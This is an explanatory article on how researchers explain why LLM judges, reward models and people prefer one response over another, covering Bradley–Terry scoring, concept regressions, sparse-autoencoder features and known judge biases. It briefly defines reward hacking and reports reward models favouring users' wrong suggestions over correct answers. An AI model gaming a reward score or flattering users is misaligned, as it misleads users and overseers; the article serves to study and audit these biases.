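# Explaining why language models prefer one response to another, across domains

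## What a preference judgement is and what would explain one

A preference judgement is a choice of the better of two responses to the same prompt. Companies that build large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, collect many of these judgements because most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write down what makes an answer good. The judgements affect what the next model learns and its place in public rankings. Because a choice alone does not include a reason, research on explaining preferences tries to identify which properties of the two responses led to the choice, and whether the same properties still matter when the subject changes from, say, cooking to law.

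### Who judges, and for what purpose

Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart (2025), in *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, distinguish three sources of preference judgements: people, LLM judges and reward models.

Preference judgements originally come from people. On Chatbot Arena, an open website, users vote between two responses, usually from different models, and the site ranks models from these votes. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two responses as if they had written the request themselves. Developers use such data to train a reward model, or they train the language model directly on the choices (direct preference optimisation).

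An LLM judge is a language model prompted to compare or grade responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reprints a well-known judge prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. It instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, write a short explanation, and finish with a verdict for one assistant or a tie. It also instructs the model to disregard the order of the responses, their length and the assistants' names, because its writers were already worried that these would affect the verdict. AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench use similar judges to rank models, and many developers also use them instead of human annotators to produce training data.

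A reward model is a model trained on preference judgements that gives each response a single score. It is usually a language model that developers have modified to output one number instead of text. Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert describes in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect preferences and fit a reward model to them. Third, they have the language model write responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards the responses that scored well. A reward model can also pick the best of several candidate responses, with no further training. Because the third step strongly optimises for the score, a property that the reward model overvalues can become more common in the responses. Reward hacking means exploiting such a property to raise the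 score without making the response better.

Typed decision models, a recent product, have made the distinction between LLM judges and reward models less clear. They read two responses and return a probability for each instead of text. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found eight of them about as accurate as current LLM judges, at roughly one thirty-seventh of the cost.

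### From two scores to one probability

A reward model produces scores and people produce choices, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns every response a positive strength, and the chance that response A beats response B is A's share of the two strengths added together. Write each strength as e raised to the power of a score r, and the rule becomes:

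P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises relative to the other.

In an invented example, a tenant asks how to recover a deposit that the landlord has held for two months. Response A is a numbered list telling the tenant to look up the local deadline, send a dated written demand, and then go to small-claims court. It also warns that the rules differ from place to place. Response B is one short paragraph assuring the tenant that the landlord has broken the law and will have to pay. A reward model scores A at 2.1 and B at 1.3. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that A is preferred is 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 69%. Scores of 12.1 and 11.3 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters.

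Training uses the same rule to fit the reward model to annotators' choices. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the annotator chose. In this example, the penalty is 0.37 if the annotator chose A and 1.17 if the annotator chose B. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty over the whole dataset.

This arithmetic doesn't show which features of the responses produced the gap of 0.8. The gap might come entirely from the warning about local rules, from the numbered list, or from a list that adds 1.1 points and a length that subtracts 0.3. A reward model that worked in any of these ways would give 69%, but a language model trained on each would learn something different. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) adds that a reward score has no clear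 meaning outside a comparison, while traditional methods of explaining a model usually need an output that one can interpret. An LLM judge does write down reasons, though they need not be the ones that drove its verdict.

### What would count as an explanation

Most explanations of preferences use concepts. A concept is a property of a response that people can name, such as clarity, refusal or, in the tenant's case, caution about local law. At first, researchers picked the concepts by hand, as Li and colleagues did in 2024 with a list of 29.

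A domain is a kind of prompt with its own subject or audience, such as legal advice, cooking or safety. The same concept can matter a lot in one domain and very little in another. Calderon and colleagues give the example of concealment, which is highly relevant to judging responses about safety but has little relevance to recipes.

A local explanation describes why a judge preferred one particular response to another, such as a list to a paragraph. A global explanation describes what a judge tends to prefer across many pairs. Researchers can build a global explanation by combining many local ones, as Jiang and colleagues do, but they cannot safely infer a local explanation from a global one. A judge that generally likes lists may still have chosen a particular response for the warning it contained.

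Researchers often measure a global tendency by the win-rate change, which is how much a feature's presence shifts the predicted chance that a response is preferred. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a feature that adds 0.4 points to a response's score raises that chance from 50% to about 60% against an equal rival. If the response was already 3 points ahead, the same feature adds less than 2 percentage points. A feature of fixed weight therefore mostly affects close comparisons, and Lukassen and colleagues found a similar pattern. In most of their tests, irrelevant cues flipped 30% of the verdicts that typed decision models had given with a probability below 0.6, and 3% of those above 0.9. Another common measure, the AUC, is used to evaluate predictors. It is the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case (say, a pair in which the judge chose the first response) above a random negative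 one, and guessing scores 0.5.

The distinction between faithful and plausible explanations causes the most trouble. A faithful explanation identifies what actually drove the judgement. A plausible one is convincing to people, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose someone explains the tenant verdict by pointing to the warning in response A. A lawyer would probably agree, because deposit rules vary and a good answer should mention that. One way to check the explanation is a counterfactual rewrite, a copy of a response edited to change one property and, as far as possible, nothing else. Suppose that deleting the warning lowers the score only from 2.1 to 2.0, but that keeping it and merging the numbered steps into a paragraph with the same wording lowers the score to 1.0, below response B's. Then the judge was responding to the list, and the explanation based on the warning was plausible but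 wrong. People may be slow to offer the faithful explanation partly because it makes the judge look rather shallow.

### The biases that prompted the search

Interest in explanations grew out of several unwelcome findings. As Lukassen and colleagues recount, Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that LLM judges favour responses based on their position, their length and whether the judge wrote them. Saito and colleagues found in the same year that LLM judges prefer longer responses more strongly than people do. By 2024, Singhal and colleagues had found that reward models also prefer longer responses, Sharma and colleagues had found that preference models choose responses that agree with the user over correct ones, and Chen and colleagues had shown that rich formatting and fake references sway both LLM and human judges.

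Those results describe judges up to 2024, and some hold less well for newer judges. The effect of position has weakened most. Lukassen and colleagues swapped the two responses and counted how many verdicts in a hundred changed, beyond those that change when the same prompt is run twice. The counts were 37 and 21 for the two 2024 judges they ran, and at most 6 for five 2026 judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Other kinds of judge still show position bias. All eight typed decision models had it, and *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found it in five reward models when several answer options appeared in one text.

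Length still affects preferences, but judges now often favour shorter responses. The same five judges of 2026 all penalise padding, which GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded. Fein and colleagues compared correct and incorrect answers to grade-school maths problems, in concise and long-winded versions. An older reward model favoured the long versions. Several newer ones marked them down, sometimes so far that a short wrong answer scored higher than a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the old preference for length. However, Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five slightly older LLM judges and found that three of them, Llama 3.3 and two Gemini 2.5 models, still clearly preferred longer responses.

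Formatting had a larger effect than anything else in Soumik's tests. He gave the judges pairs with identical content, one in markdown (headings, bullet points, bold type) and one in plain prose, and subtracted the share of verdicts for prose from the share for markdown. The difference was 0.10 for GPT-4o and between 0.40 and 0.76 for the other four judges. Two human annotators who read 30 of the pairs chose markdown only 57% of the time on average, so readability probably does not explain the judges' preference. The evidence comes from a single author, who generated the pairs for these tests, and none of his judges dates from 2026. Lukassen and colleagues did not test markdown, so it is unknown whether the newest judges also favour it.

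Reward models can prefer agreement with the user over a correct answer. Fein and colleagues chose questions that each reward model could answer correctly and then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five models favoured the wrong suggestion in about 24% to 63% of cases. Human preference data may not fully explain this, because Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found only a weak preference for agreement in it. In HH-RLHF the preferred response was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Much of this preference came from cases where the user was right and agreement was the proper response. Counting how often the more agreeable response won would not have shown this,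 so an explanation based on agreement also needs to account for whether the user was right.

The evidence that judges favour writing like their own is the weakest. Soumik's results differed from judge to judge, but *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark for judges that handle images as well as text, reports that they tend to score their own responses higher. Fein and colleagues found that reward model scores correlate with how closely a response matches the style of particular language models, but only at about 0.1 on average, and a closer match can lower the score as easily as raise it.

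Lukassen and colleagues found that an emotional tone or an invented citation sways the judges of 2026 about as much as it swayed those of 2024, although the rewrites that add the tone may also make a response less clear. The effect of length, however, has reversed for many judges. Anyone who fixed a list of concepts in 2024 and assumed the direction of each one's effect would need a way to notice such a change.

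Researchers have tried five ways to explain a preference judgement. Calderon and colleagues have an LLM propose named concepts, then fit a weight to each, with adjustments for every domain. Feature-discovery methods automatically search the responses for differences that predict the choice, and name them afterwards. Rewriting experiments, such as those of Jiang and colleagues, edit a response and score it again. Other researchers look for the reason in the numbers a reward model computes before it produces a score. The easiest method is to ask the judge why it chose as it did and take its answer as the explanation.

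People who favour these routes disagree about whether the reasons behind a judge's choices in one domain carry over to another. They also disagree about how to show that an explanation is right, since predicting a verdict, reversing it and convincing a reader are different things. There is also disagreement about how much explanations have contributed to audits of judges and reward models, since a simple bias test may find the same fault without an explanation.

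## Explaining by named concepts weighted for each domain

People who compare two answers usually give reasons such as "clearer" or "too cautious". Explaining preferences by named concepts uses the same kind of reasons. A researcher scores both responses on a list of concepts, fits a weight to each concept so that the weighted sum of the scores predicts the judge's choices, and presents the weights as the explanation.

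The main advantage is that a reader can redo the model's arithmetic by hand. If accuracy has a weight of 0, for example, it made no difference to the prediction. Accuracy may still have made a difference to the judge if the simple model imitates the judge poorly.

There is also an argument for limiting the model to concepts that people would recognise as reasons. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) points out that two options usually differ in many ways at once, and that a standard preference model treats every difference as an equally plausible cause. A person who hears that a student chose Brown University over Penn State will think of small classes, not of Brown's earlier place in the alphabet. A list of named concepts similarly directs a model towards plausible reasons. The argument works better for human choices than for LLM judges, some of which respond to things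 nobody would offer as a reason, such as which response came first.

### Lists that researchers wrote by hand

The early studies used one list of concepts for every kind of prompt. The best-known example is the list of 29 concepts that Li and colleagues used in 2024. Calderon and colleagues report that people in that study gave the most weight to clarity and good formatting, while GPT-4 gave the most to the absence of severe errors. Sharma and colleagues fitted a similar regression in a study of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and found that people gave a lot of weight to an authoritative tone.

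Later work kept the fixed list but examined differences between judges and between topics. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024) starts from a set of factors such as fluency and length, and finds that LLMs rank some of them differently from people. The gap was smaller when the LLMs judged text than when they wrote it. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025) relates people's ratings of chatbot responses to chosen attributes. The weight on reasoning and nuance was 1.04 over all conversations but 0.77 in unguided ones, so even a concept that always helps may help more in some conversations than in others.

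*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) sorts preferences into 21 named categories and compares how often each comes up in a topic, such as the arts and humanities, with how often it comes up overall. In one of its studies, participants were told which of two responses most people preferred and ticked the reasons they thought applied. Their answers show which reasons people find plausible, but can't show what drove the original choices.

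A fixed list is limited because it can only give weight to concepts its writers thought of. Few people writing a general list would include whether a recipe can be modified or whether a programming answer mentions software versions.

### Having a language model propose the concepts

Calderon and colleagues have an LLM write the list of concepts. They collected 800 pairs of responses in each of eight domains and used half of them only to find concepts. Five domains come from Reddit: general questions, travel, food, law, and book and film recommendations. A sixth, software questions, comes from Stack Overflow. The last two are existing datasets, PKU (safety) and UltraFeedback (general requests).

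The LLM, Gemini 1.5 Pro, first labels each query with a subdomain and a task. Within food, for instance, baking is a subdomain and suggesting a recipe is a task. The researchers then draw 300 batches of five pairs, and the pairs in a batch may share a subdomain, a task, both or neither. Grouping similar queries encourages the LLM to identify what matters for that kind of query.

For each batch, the LLM proposes ten concepts that might explain the choices and describes each in a sentence. Depending on the batch, the researchers ask it why one response won or why the other lost, and sometimes they show it only one of the two. In early trials the LLM kept returning to general concepts such as helpfulness. The researchers therefore set aside ten of these, including clarity, accuracy and safety, and in half of the batches told the LLM to propose something completely different.

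Many of the proposals are duplicates. Calderon and colleagues flag any two concepts that share a word stem and ask the LLM whether they mean the same thing. Removing the duplicates leaves 624 concepts. Of these, 75 appeared in at least four of the eight domains and are treated as shared. Each domain also has its own concepts, from 58 for law to 151 for UltraFeedback. Because the filter only compares concepts with a common stem, near-synonyms can remain. The shared list includes both helpfulness and usefulness, and both accuracy and factuality. The LLM then writes a definition of each concept that says what a high and a low score would indicate.

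People's choices seem to have little influence on which concepts the LLM proposes. In a preliminary run, Calderon and colleagues replaced the human choices with those of another model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and got mostly the same concepts. They suspect that the LLM's proposals depend mainly on the text of the responses and little on which one was chosen. If so, the concepts are a list of ways in which responses differ, and the regression is needed to identify which of those differences matter.

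### Scoring the responses on each concept

Calderon and colleagues try two ways of getting the numbers the regression needs. In both, the LLM first picks out the concepts relevant to the pair.

In the comparison version, the LLM receives both responses and compares how well they fit the definition of each concept. The concept's value is 1 if the first response fits better, −1 if the second does, and 0 if they fit equally well or the concept is irrelevant. The LLM then repeats the comparison with the responses in the opposite order. If the two results conflict, the value is 0.

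In the ratings version, the LLM rates each response separately on each concept, from 1 to 7. A concept's value is the first response's rating minus the second's. In the previous section's example, a tenant wants a deposit back. If the numbered list gets 6 for practical advice and the reassuring paragraph gets 3, the value is 3 in the ratings version and 1 in the comparison version.

Both versions depend on the LLM applying concepts roughly as a person would. To check this, Calderon and colleagues had six students each compare 40 pairs on ten concepts. Agreement between two students averaged 0.27 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The LLM's agreement with the students' majority verdict was 0.33. A statistical test for whether an LLM can replace a human annotator gave an advantage probability of 0.85, meaning that 85% of the LLM's annotations were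 at least as close to the majority verdict as those of individual students.

This is decent evidence that the LLM can do the job about as well as a student. It is weaker evidence that the concepts are well defined, since the students often disagreed about how to apply them. The students made only direct comparisons, but Calderon and colleagues' charts of what people and judges prefer are based on the 1–7 ratings.

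### The regression

Calderon and colleagues call their model a hierarchical multi-domain regression. It takes the values x₁, x₂ and so on for a pair, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results:

z = (b₁ + s₁)x₁ + (b₂ + s₂)x₂ + …

P(first response preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second line is the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry model, with z in place of the difference between two reward scores. Each weight is the sum of a shared part, b, which is the same in every domain, and a deviation, s, which is specific to one domain. For example, if practical advice has b = 0.06, and s = 0.08 in law, its weight is 0.14 for legal questions and 0.06 in any domain where s = 0.

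Training looks for the values of b and s that make the following sum as small as possible:

loss(b + s) + α × loss(b) + λ_b × |b| + λ_s × |s|

The loss is the same penalty used to train reward models. |b| is the sum of the absolute values of all shared weights, and |s| is the same sum for the deviations in all domains. The numbers α, λ_b and λ_s set how much each term counts.

The first term fits the choices in every domain, but it doesn't determine how to divide a weight between b and s, because adding 0.1 to b and subtracting 0.1 from s in all eight domains leaves every prediction unchanged. The second term helps determine the division by requiring b to predict choices without s. A researcher can then apply the shared weights b to a new domain for which no deviations s exist.

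The last two terms are sparsity penalties, which push small weights to exactly zero. The penalty on b keeps the shared list short enough to read. The penalty on s lets a domain's weights differ from the shared ones only where this fits the data sufficiently better. Together they also discourage duplication, since a weight common to all domains usually adds less penalty when it is stored once in b than eight times in s.

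Most concepts drop out as a result. With penalties in the middle of the range that Calderon and colleagues tried, the model of human choices kept 18 of the 75 shared concepts, plus an average of 27 deviations per domain. These numbers depend heavily on the penalties. Raising λ_b from the bottom of the range to the top cut the shared concepts from 52 to 6. The concepts with the largest weights stayed roughly the same, so the top of a list is fairly trustworthy, but the absence of a minor concept means very little.

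### From a weight to a lift

A weight of 0.14 is hard to interpret, so Calderon and colleagues convert it to a lift, the relative increase in the predicted probability when a concept's value goes up by one unit. In the ratings version, one unit is one point on the 7-point scale.

The conversion takes two steps. The slope of the logistic function at probability P is P(1 − P), so adding a small weight w to z raises P by about P(1 − P)w. Dividing by P gives the relative increase:

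lift ≈ (1 − P) × w

This lift is local because P depends on the pair. The global lift is the average over all pairs. The researchers include each pair in the data twice, once in each order, and if the model gives one order a probability of 0.7, it gives the other 0.3. P therefore averages 0.5, and the global lift is about 0.5w, or 50w per cent.

With a shared weight of b = 0.06 and a deviation of s = 0.08 for legal questions, practical advice has a global lift of 50 × 0.14 = 7% in that domain. The shared weight contributes 3 points of the lift and the deviation contributes 4. Lift is relative, so a 7% lift would raise the win rate in an even match from 50% to 53.5%, a change of 3.5 percentage points.

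If practical advice is the only concept with a weight, the list's 3-point lead over the tenant's other response gives z = 3 × 0.14 = 0.42, and the predicted probability that the list wins is about 60.3%. One more point would raise it to 63.6%, a local lift of about 5.5%, compared with 7% when the responses are evenly matched.

The approximation works well for small weights. All the weights in Calderon and colleagues' models are below 0.25, which keeps the error in the probability to about 0.3 percentage points and means no concept has a global lift above 12.5%. In these models, a typical verdict therefore comes from several modest advantages or from a large gap on one or two concepts.

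### How well the concepts predict choices

The weights are worth interpreting only if they predict the choices reasonably well. Calderon and colleagues trained the regression on 2,800 pairs from all eight domains, tested it on another 400, and averaged the results over 25 random splits. They compared it with judges and reward models that produce no explanations for their choices.

| Predictor of human choices | Preference data it used | Mean accuracy |
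| --- | --- | --- |
| Concepts, ratings version | Training pairs from the eight domains | 66.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, majority of eight runs | Ten examples in each prompt | 66.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | Training pairs from the eight domains | 65.8% |
| Concepts, comparison version | Training pairs from the eight domains | 65.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, single prompt | None from these domains | 64.6% |
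| GPT-4o, single prompt | None from these domains | 64.0% |
| Skywork 8B reward model | Its own earlier training data | 58.3% |

One sentence of the preprint swaps the figures for the two concept versions, but its tables consistently give them in this order.

The concept model has an advantage over an LLM judge that was given no examples of how Reddit users vote. The fine-tuned Llama model is a fairer comparison, because it was trained on the same data and could use anything in the text. It did no better than the concept model. On this data, at least, using a model that people can read did not lower average accuracy.

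The averages conceal large differences within domains. On law, the ratings version scored 71.2% and the comparison version 62.3%, but on software the comparison version did better, with 70.8% against 63.8%. The way the same concepts are scored can therefore make a considerable difference to how well a model does in a particular domain. On the safety data, the concept models scored 58.1% and 61.0%, below the 67.5% that GPT-4o reached when it reasoned before answering.

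An accuracy of 66% compares with 50% for guessing. Prolific, a company that sells human data, also could not get above roughly 66% when it tried to predict people's choices from measured features of conversations and quality scores from an LLM. Sentence embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers, did worse at about 59%. Prolific found that prediction was easy when one response was clearly better and difficult when the two looked similar on everything it could score. The two 66% figures probably match by coincidence, since the data are different, but both results suggest that named concepts miss much of what decides close choices between responses. Some of those choices may also have no stable reason.

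LLM judges are easier to predict than people. Besides human choices, Calderon and colleagues explained the preferences of nine LLM judge set-ups, which used Gemini 1.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 models, and two reward models, QRM and Skywork. The comparison version predicted between 78% and 85% of the LLM judges' verdicts. These figures exclude pairs on which a judge's verdict changed when the order of the responses changed, about a fifth of all pairs for Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini. None of the models is newer than 2024, so the weights are better evidence about the method than about judges in use now.

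To test whether the concept model had learned only what LLMs in general like, Calderon and colleagues used each judge to predict the others. The best predictor of GPT-4o from another model family got 76.8% of its verdicts right, against 80.0% for the concepts, so the concept model had learned something specific to GPT-4o, though the margin is fairly small. Gemini 1.5 Pro's verdicts were the most predictable, at 84% to 85%, but a possible problem with this result is that the same model scored the concepts. If it tends to give higher scores on every concept to a response it likes, its scores partly reflect the verdict they are supposed to explain.

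The concepts predicted only about 70% of the reward models' choices. This is a real limitation, given how directly their scores shape other models.

### What people and judges weighed

In the shared weights, people emphasized clarity, authority and confidence most, which fits what earlier studies with hand-picked lists found. People and LLM judges both gave a lot of weight to expertise and depth of knowledge. Helpfulness ranked high for the LLMs, and Calderon and colleagues think this is because developers train them to be helpful. Both reward models had neutrality at the top of their shared lists.

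Many of the largest weights belonged to concepts specific to one domain. For legal questions, people favoured responses that avoided self-promotion. For software, they favoured answers that were self-contained and answers that took account of software versions. These preferences seem sensible, and they involve the kind of concept a general list would leave out.

GPT-4o and people differ most strikingly on accuracy and factuality, which are among GPT-4o's top ten shared concepts but have no shared weight for people. Calderon and colleagues suggest that non-experts on Reddit reward answers that sound knowledgeable because they can't easily check them, and that LLMs are better at checking. That may well be true, but the evidence isn't strong. An LLM judged which response was more accurate, so GPT-4o's weight on accuracy may partly reflect similar beliefs in the two LLMs. Human voters may also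 have rewarded accuracy without it showing up in the weights, because accurate answers probably tend to score well on expertise too. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) notes of its own regression that a model can move weight from one feature to a correlated one that predicts better.

Accuracy did matter in some domains. It is among the top ten concepts for human choices of book and film recommendations, and factuality is among the top ten for UltraFeedback. Calderon and colleagues include UltraFeedback in their results for human choices, but GPT-4 supplied the preferences in that dataset, so the result is little evidence of what people prefer.

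In the Reddit and Stack Overflow pairs, the winning response needed at least 15 upvotes and at least twice as many as the loser. It also had to appear later in the thread, so that it couldn't win merely by being early, and the two responses had to be of similar length. These criteria are a reasonable way to get clean labels, but matching the lengths leaves the method little chance of detecting a preference for long or short responses.

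### Objections about linearity and cost

The regression adds up the effect of each concept separately, but in real preferences the effect of one concept may depend on another. For example, agreeing with the user is a merit only when the user is right, and a single weight for agreement can only reflect its average effect. Calderon and colleagues accept that a linear model may miss such things. They chose one deliberately because people understand linear models better, especially those with few features, and they cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) as evidence.

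The fine-tuned Llama model's result supports the reply, because that model could use combinations of properties and still predicted human choices no better. The deviations also let a concept's weight depend on the domain, which is one sort of combination. But equal average accuracy doesn't rule out a serious mistake about a rare combination, which might matter to someone auditing a judge.

Cost is the other practical objection. The method needs LLM calls to propose concepts, remove duplicates and score every pair, and the whole project cost about $2,000. Calderon and colleagues reply that most of this is a one-off expense. Once they have scored the pairs, they can explain another judge by collecting its verdicts and refitting the regression, without new concept scores. This is a good answer for someone who wants global explanations of many judges, but a weaker one for someone who wants a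 local explanation of each new verdict, because the LLM has to score every new pair. Sparsity lowers that cost, because only concepts with non-zero weights need scores.

Calderon and colleagues also concede that their weights are not causal effects, which is the main reason other researchers prefer to edit responses and score them again. The paper's evidence that the weights matter includes a test in which judges preferred responses that another LLM had written using the judges' top concepts.

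### Letting people correct the weights

If people think in named concepts, they should be able to say when a model has their preferences wrong. Wojtowicz and colleagues have built a system that lets them do so. It also uses an LLM to find the concepts, but the LLM is not shown anyone's choices. The LLM writes reasons for choosing each option in a pair, then condenses the reasons from all the pairs into 10 or 15 dimensions. Each dimension has a name and a description of its two ends. For films, one dimension is emotional depth, which runs from *Meet the Spartans* to *The Color Purple*.

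The LLM then compares options on each named dimension, and a Bradley–Terry model turns those comparisons into scores. For each dimension, a regression finds the direction in the text embedding space that best matches the scores. The system can then place any new option on every dimension from its embedding alone, without the repeated LLM scoring that makes Calderon and colleagues' local explanations expensive.

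When a participant makes a choice, the system shows a few sentences about what it would infer, using grades that run from "prefer to skip" to "love". In one version the participant confirms or removes each sentence, and in another they can change the grade. The system averages these corrections into a set of stated weights, θ̄, and looks for the participant's weights, θ, by minimising:

loss(θ) + (λ/2) × ‖θ‖² + (μ/2) × ‖θ − θ̄‖²

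The first term fits the participant's choices, the second keeps the weights small, and the third pulls them towards what the participant said. If μ is 0, the corrections have no effect. The larger μ is, the more choices it takes to override them.

Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two pre-registered experiments, one on moral dilemmas with 450 people and one on films with 449. Limiting the model to the named dimensions improved its predictions of held-out choices, and participants' corrections improved them further. Participants also preferred the resulting descriptions of their tastes. The gain in prediction is the more useful finding, because people can prefer an inaccurate description of themselves.

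Neither experiment involved responses from language models, and there are signs that these would be harder. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that their dimensions captured roughly 14% to 17% of the variation in the options' embeddings for moral dilemmas, films and wines, but 6% for LLM responses, even with 15 dimensions. Much of the remaining 94% may have nothing to do with preferences, so the low figure doesn't show that the dimensions would predict badly. But the remainder could also include many differences between responses that affect a choice and that neither the LLM nor the person correcting it thought to name.

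## Explaining by features found automatically in the differences between responses

Researchers who favour automatic discovery want the list of concepts to come from the data rather than from what a person or an LLM thought to include. They first find how the responses in a dataset regularly differ, then name the differences and check which of them predict the choices.

An LLM asked for concepts tends to give general ones, as Calderon and colleagues' LLM did. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) argues that human feedback has many quirks researchers would not expect. For example, they found that annotators of the Community Alignment dataset tend to reject responses that emphasise environmental sustainability. This would have been easy to test for, but nobody had much reason to try.

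### How a sparse autoencoder works

The method starts from text embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The numbers are hard to interpret one at a time because a property such as formality affects many of them and each number reflects many properties.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-describes such a list of numbers (a vector) as a few active features out of many. It has two halves, an encoder and a decoder, which *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) writes as follows:

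z = f(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = g(W_d z + b_d)

The encoder multiplies the vector h by a table of weights, W_e, adds constants, b_e, and applies a simple function, f. The result, z, has one value for each feature. The decoder uses its own weights and constants to turn z into ĥ, an approximation of h.

Training adjusts the weights to bring ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping all but a few of the values in z at zero. This constraint stops the network from spreading each property over many features, as the embedding does, so each feature has to account for a good deal of a vector on its own. Such features often correspond to something a person can recognise, although training doesn't guarantee this.

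Researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders on the activations of language models, including reward models, and the results have been mixed. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that autoencoders are good at finding concepts nobody has specified, though other methods may work better when the user already knows which concept to look for. They attribute the negative results to tasks where the concept was already known. Movva is an author of both papers, so this isn't independent support for his method, but the distinction is reasonable. It also implies that other methods may be better for measuring a feature once an autoencoder has found it.

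### From pairs of responses to named features

Movva and colleagues embed both responses in a pair as vectors of 1,536 numbers and subtract one vector from the other, which should cancel out much of what the responses have in common, such as their topic. They then train a separate autoencoder on these differences for each dataset. Each autoencoder has 32 features, about four of which are active in an average pair. They don't use the annotators' choices at this stage.

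Most sparse autoencoders allow features to have only positive values. Movva and colleagues also allow negative values, so that a single feature can show which response has more of a property. In the example of the tenant who wants a deposit back, the differences between the numbered list and the reassuring paragraph might be 1.8 for list formatting, 0.9 for caution about local rules, 0.6 for recommending a formal procedure, −0.7 for reassurance, and zero for the other 28 features.

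Using 32 features is a compromise. On Community Alignment, an autoencoder with 128 features produced 72 that were distinct and describable, compared with 24 from the one with 32. However, a larger share of its features overlapped, and across the datasets the extra features didn't improve predictions of people's choices. Retraining with a different random seed or embedding model gave similar features on HH-RLHF, the only dataset on which Movva and colleagues tried this.

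At this point a feature is only a column of numbers. To name it, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which the feature is especially strong and describes what distinguishes the two responses. GPT-5-mini then judges which response better fits the description in each of 300 other pairs where the feature is active. The description is kept if these judgments correlate with the feature's values strongly enough to rule out chance. GPT-5 makes five attempts at describing each feature, and only the best description is used.

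On average, 19.6 of the 32 features ended up with a valid description. When Movva and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, the average fell to 4.9. This is good evidence that sparsity helps produce features people can name. The test is fairly lenient, though. With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, and the average was 0.33, so a description may cover only part of what activates a feature. Movva and colleagues advise users to treat the descriptions as a starting point and read the underlying pairs. The LLM can also bias the descriptions, since it may describe an unfamiliar pattern in familiar words.

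The last step brings in the annotators' choices. For each feature, Movva and colleagues fit a logistic regression:

P(first response preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + βz + γx)))

Here z is the feature's value, x is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. Including x controls for length, so that a feature doesn't seem to affect preference merely because it is common in longer responses. The win-rate change comes from a version of this regression that uses only the sign of z. It compares pairs in which the first response has more of the feature with pairs in which the second has more. On Chatbot Arena, for example, heavier markdown formatting has a win-rate change of +19 percentage points. Each feature has its own regression, so the same effect can be attributed to two features that often occur together.

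### What a dataset can measure and what its annotators express

Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from the preferences its annotators express. A dataset can measure a preference only if the two responses in a pair sometimes differ in the relevant property. If the responses in every pair give the same kind of advice, whether secular or traditional, we can't tell from the choices which kind people prefer. An expressed preference is a measurable one that also predicts the annotators' choices.

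PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators almost the same instructions, to start conversations about values, but the two datasets yield different features because their responses were generated differently. PRISM's responses came from 21 different models, and its features mostly capture whether a response engages with a subject such as abortion or declines to discuss it. Community Alignment had a single model write four responses with diverse values, and its features capture differences in content, such as whether a travel recommendation is for luxury or budget hotels. An explanation fitted to PRISM would therefore include plenty about evasiveness and little about hotels, even if its annotators had strong views on both.

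Finding the measurable preferences requires no annotations, so a developer can check whether the responses differ in the intended ways before paying anyone to compare them. This is probably one of the method's most practical uses.

Developers would want to know about some of the expressed preferences. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request is associated with a 31-point drop in win rate, and Movva and colleagues later used this feature to relabel unsafe choices. In HH-RLHF, expressing uncertainty or deflecting is associated with a 14-point drop. Some features have opposite effects in different datasets.

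The preference against sustainability in Community Alignment is among the largest, at −34 points. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to what the users had asked. The feature correctly describes the losing responses, but it isn't evidence of hostility to environmentalism, which would be surprising given that 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these choices might still learn to mark down sustainability, even where a user wants to hear about it. Movva and colleagues therefore point out that a model can learn a feature even if it didn't cause people's choices.

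### How well the features hold up

If the features capture what annotators respond to, they should predict the annotators' choices. Across five datasets, their average AUC was 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model that Movva and colleagues fine-tuned on the same choices. The features therefore achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing, which is a lot for four active features per pair.

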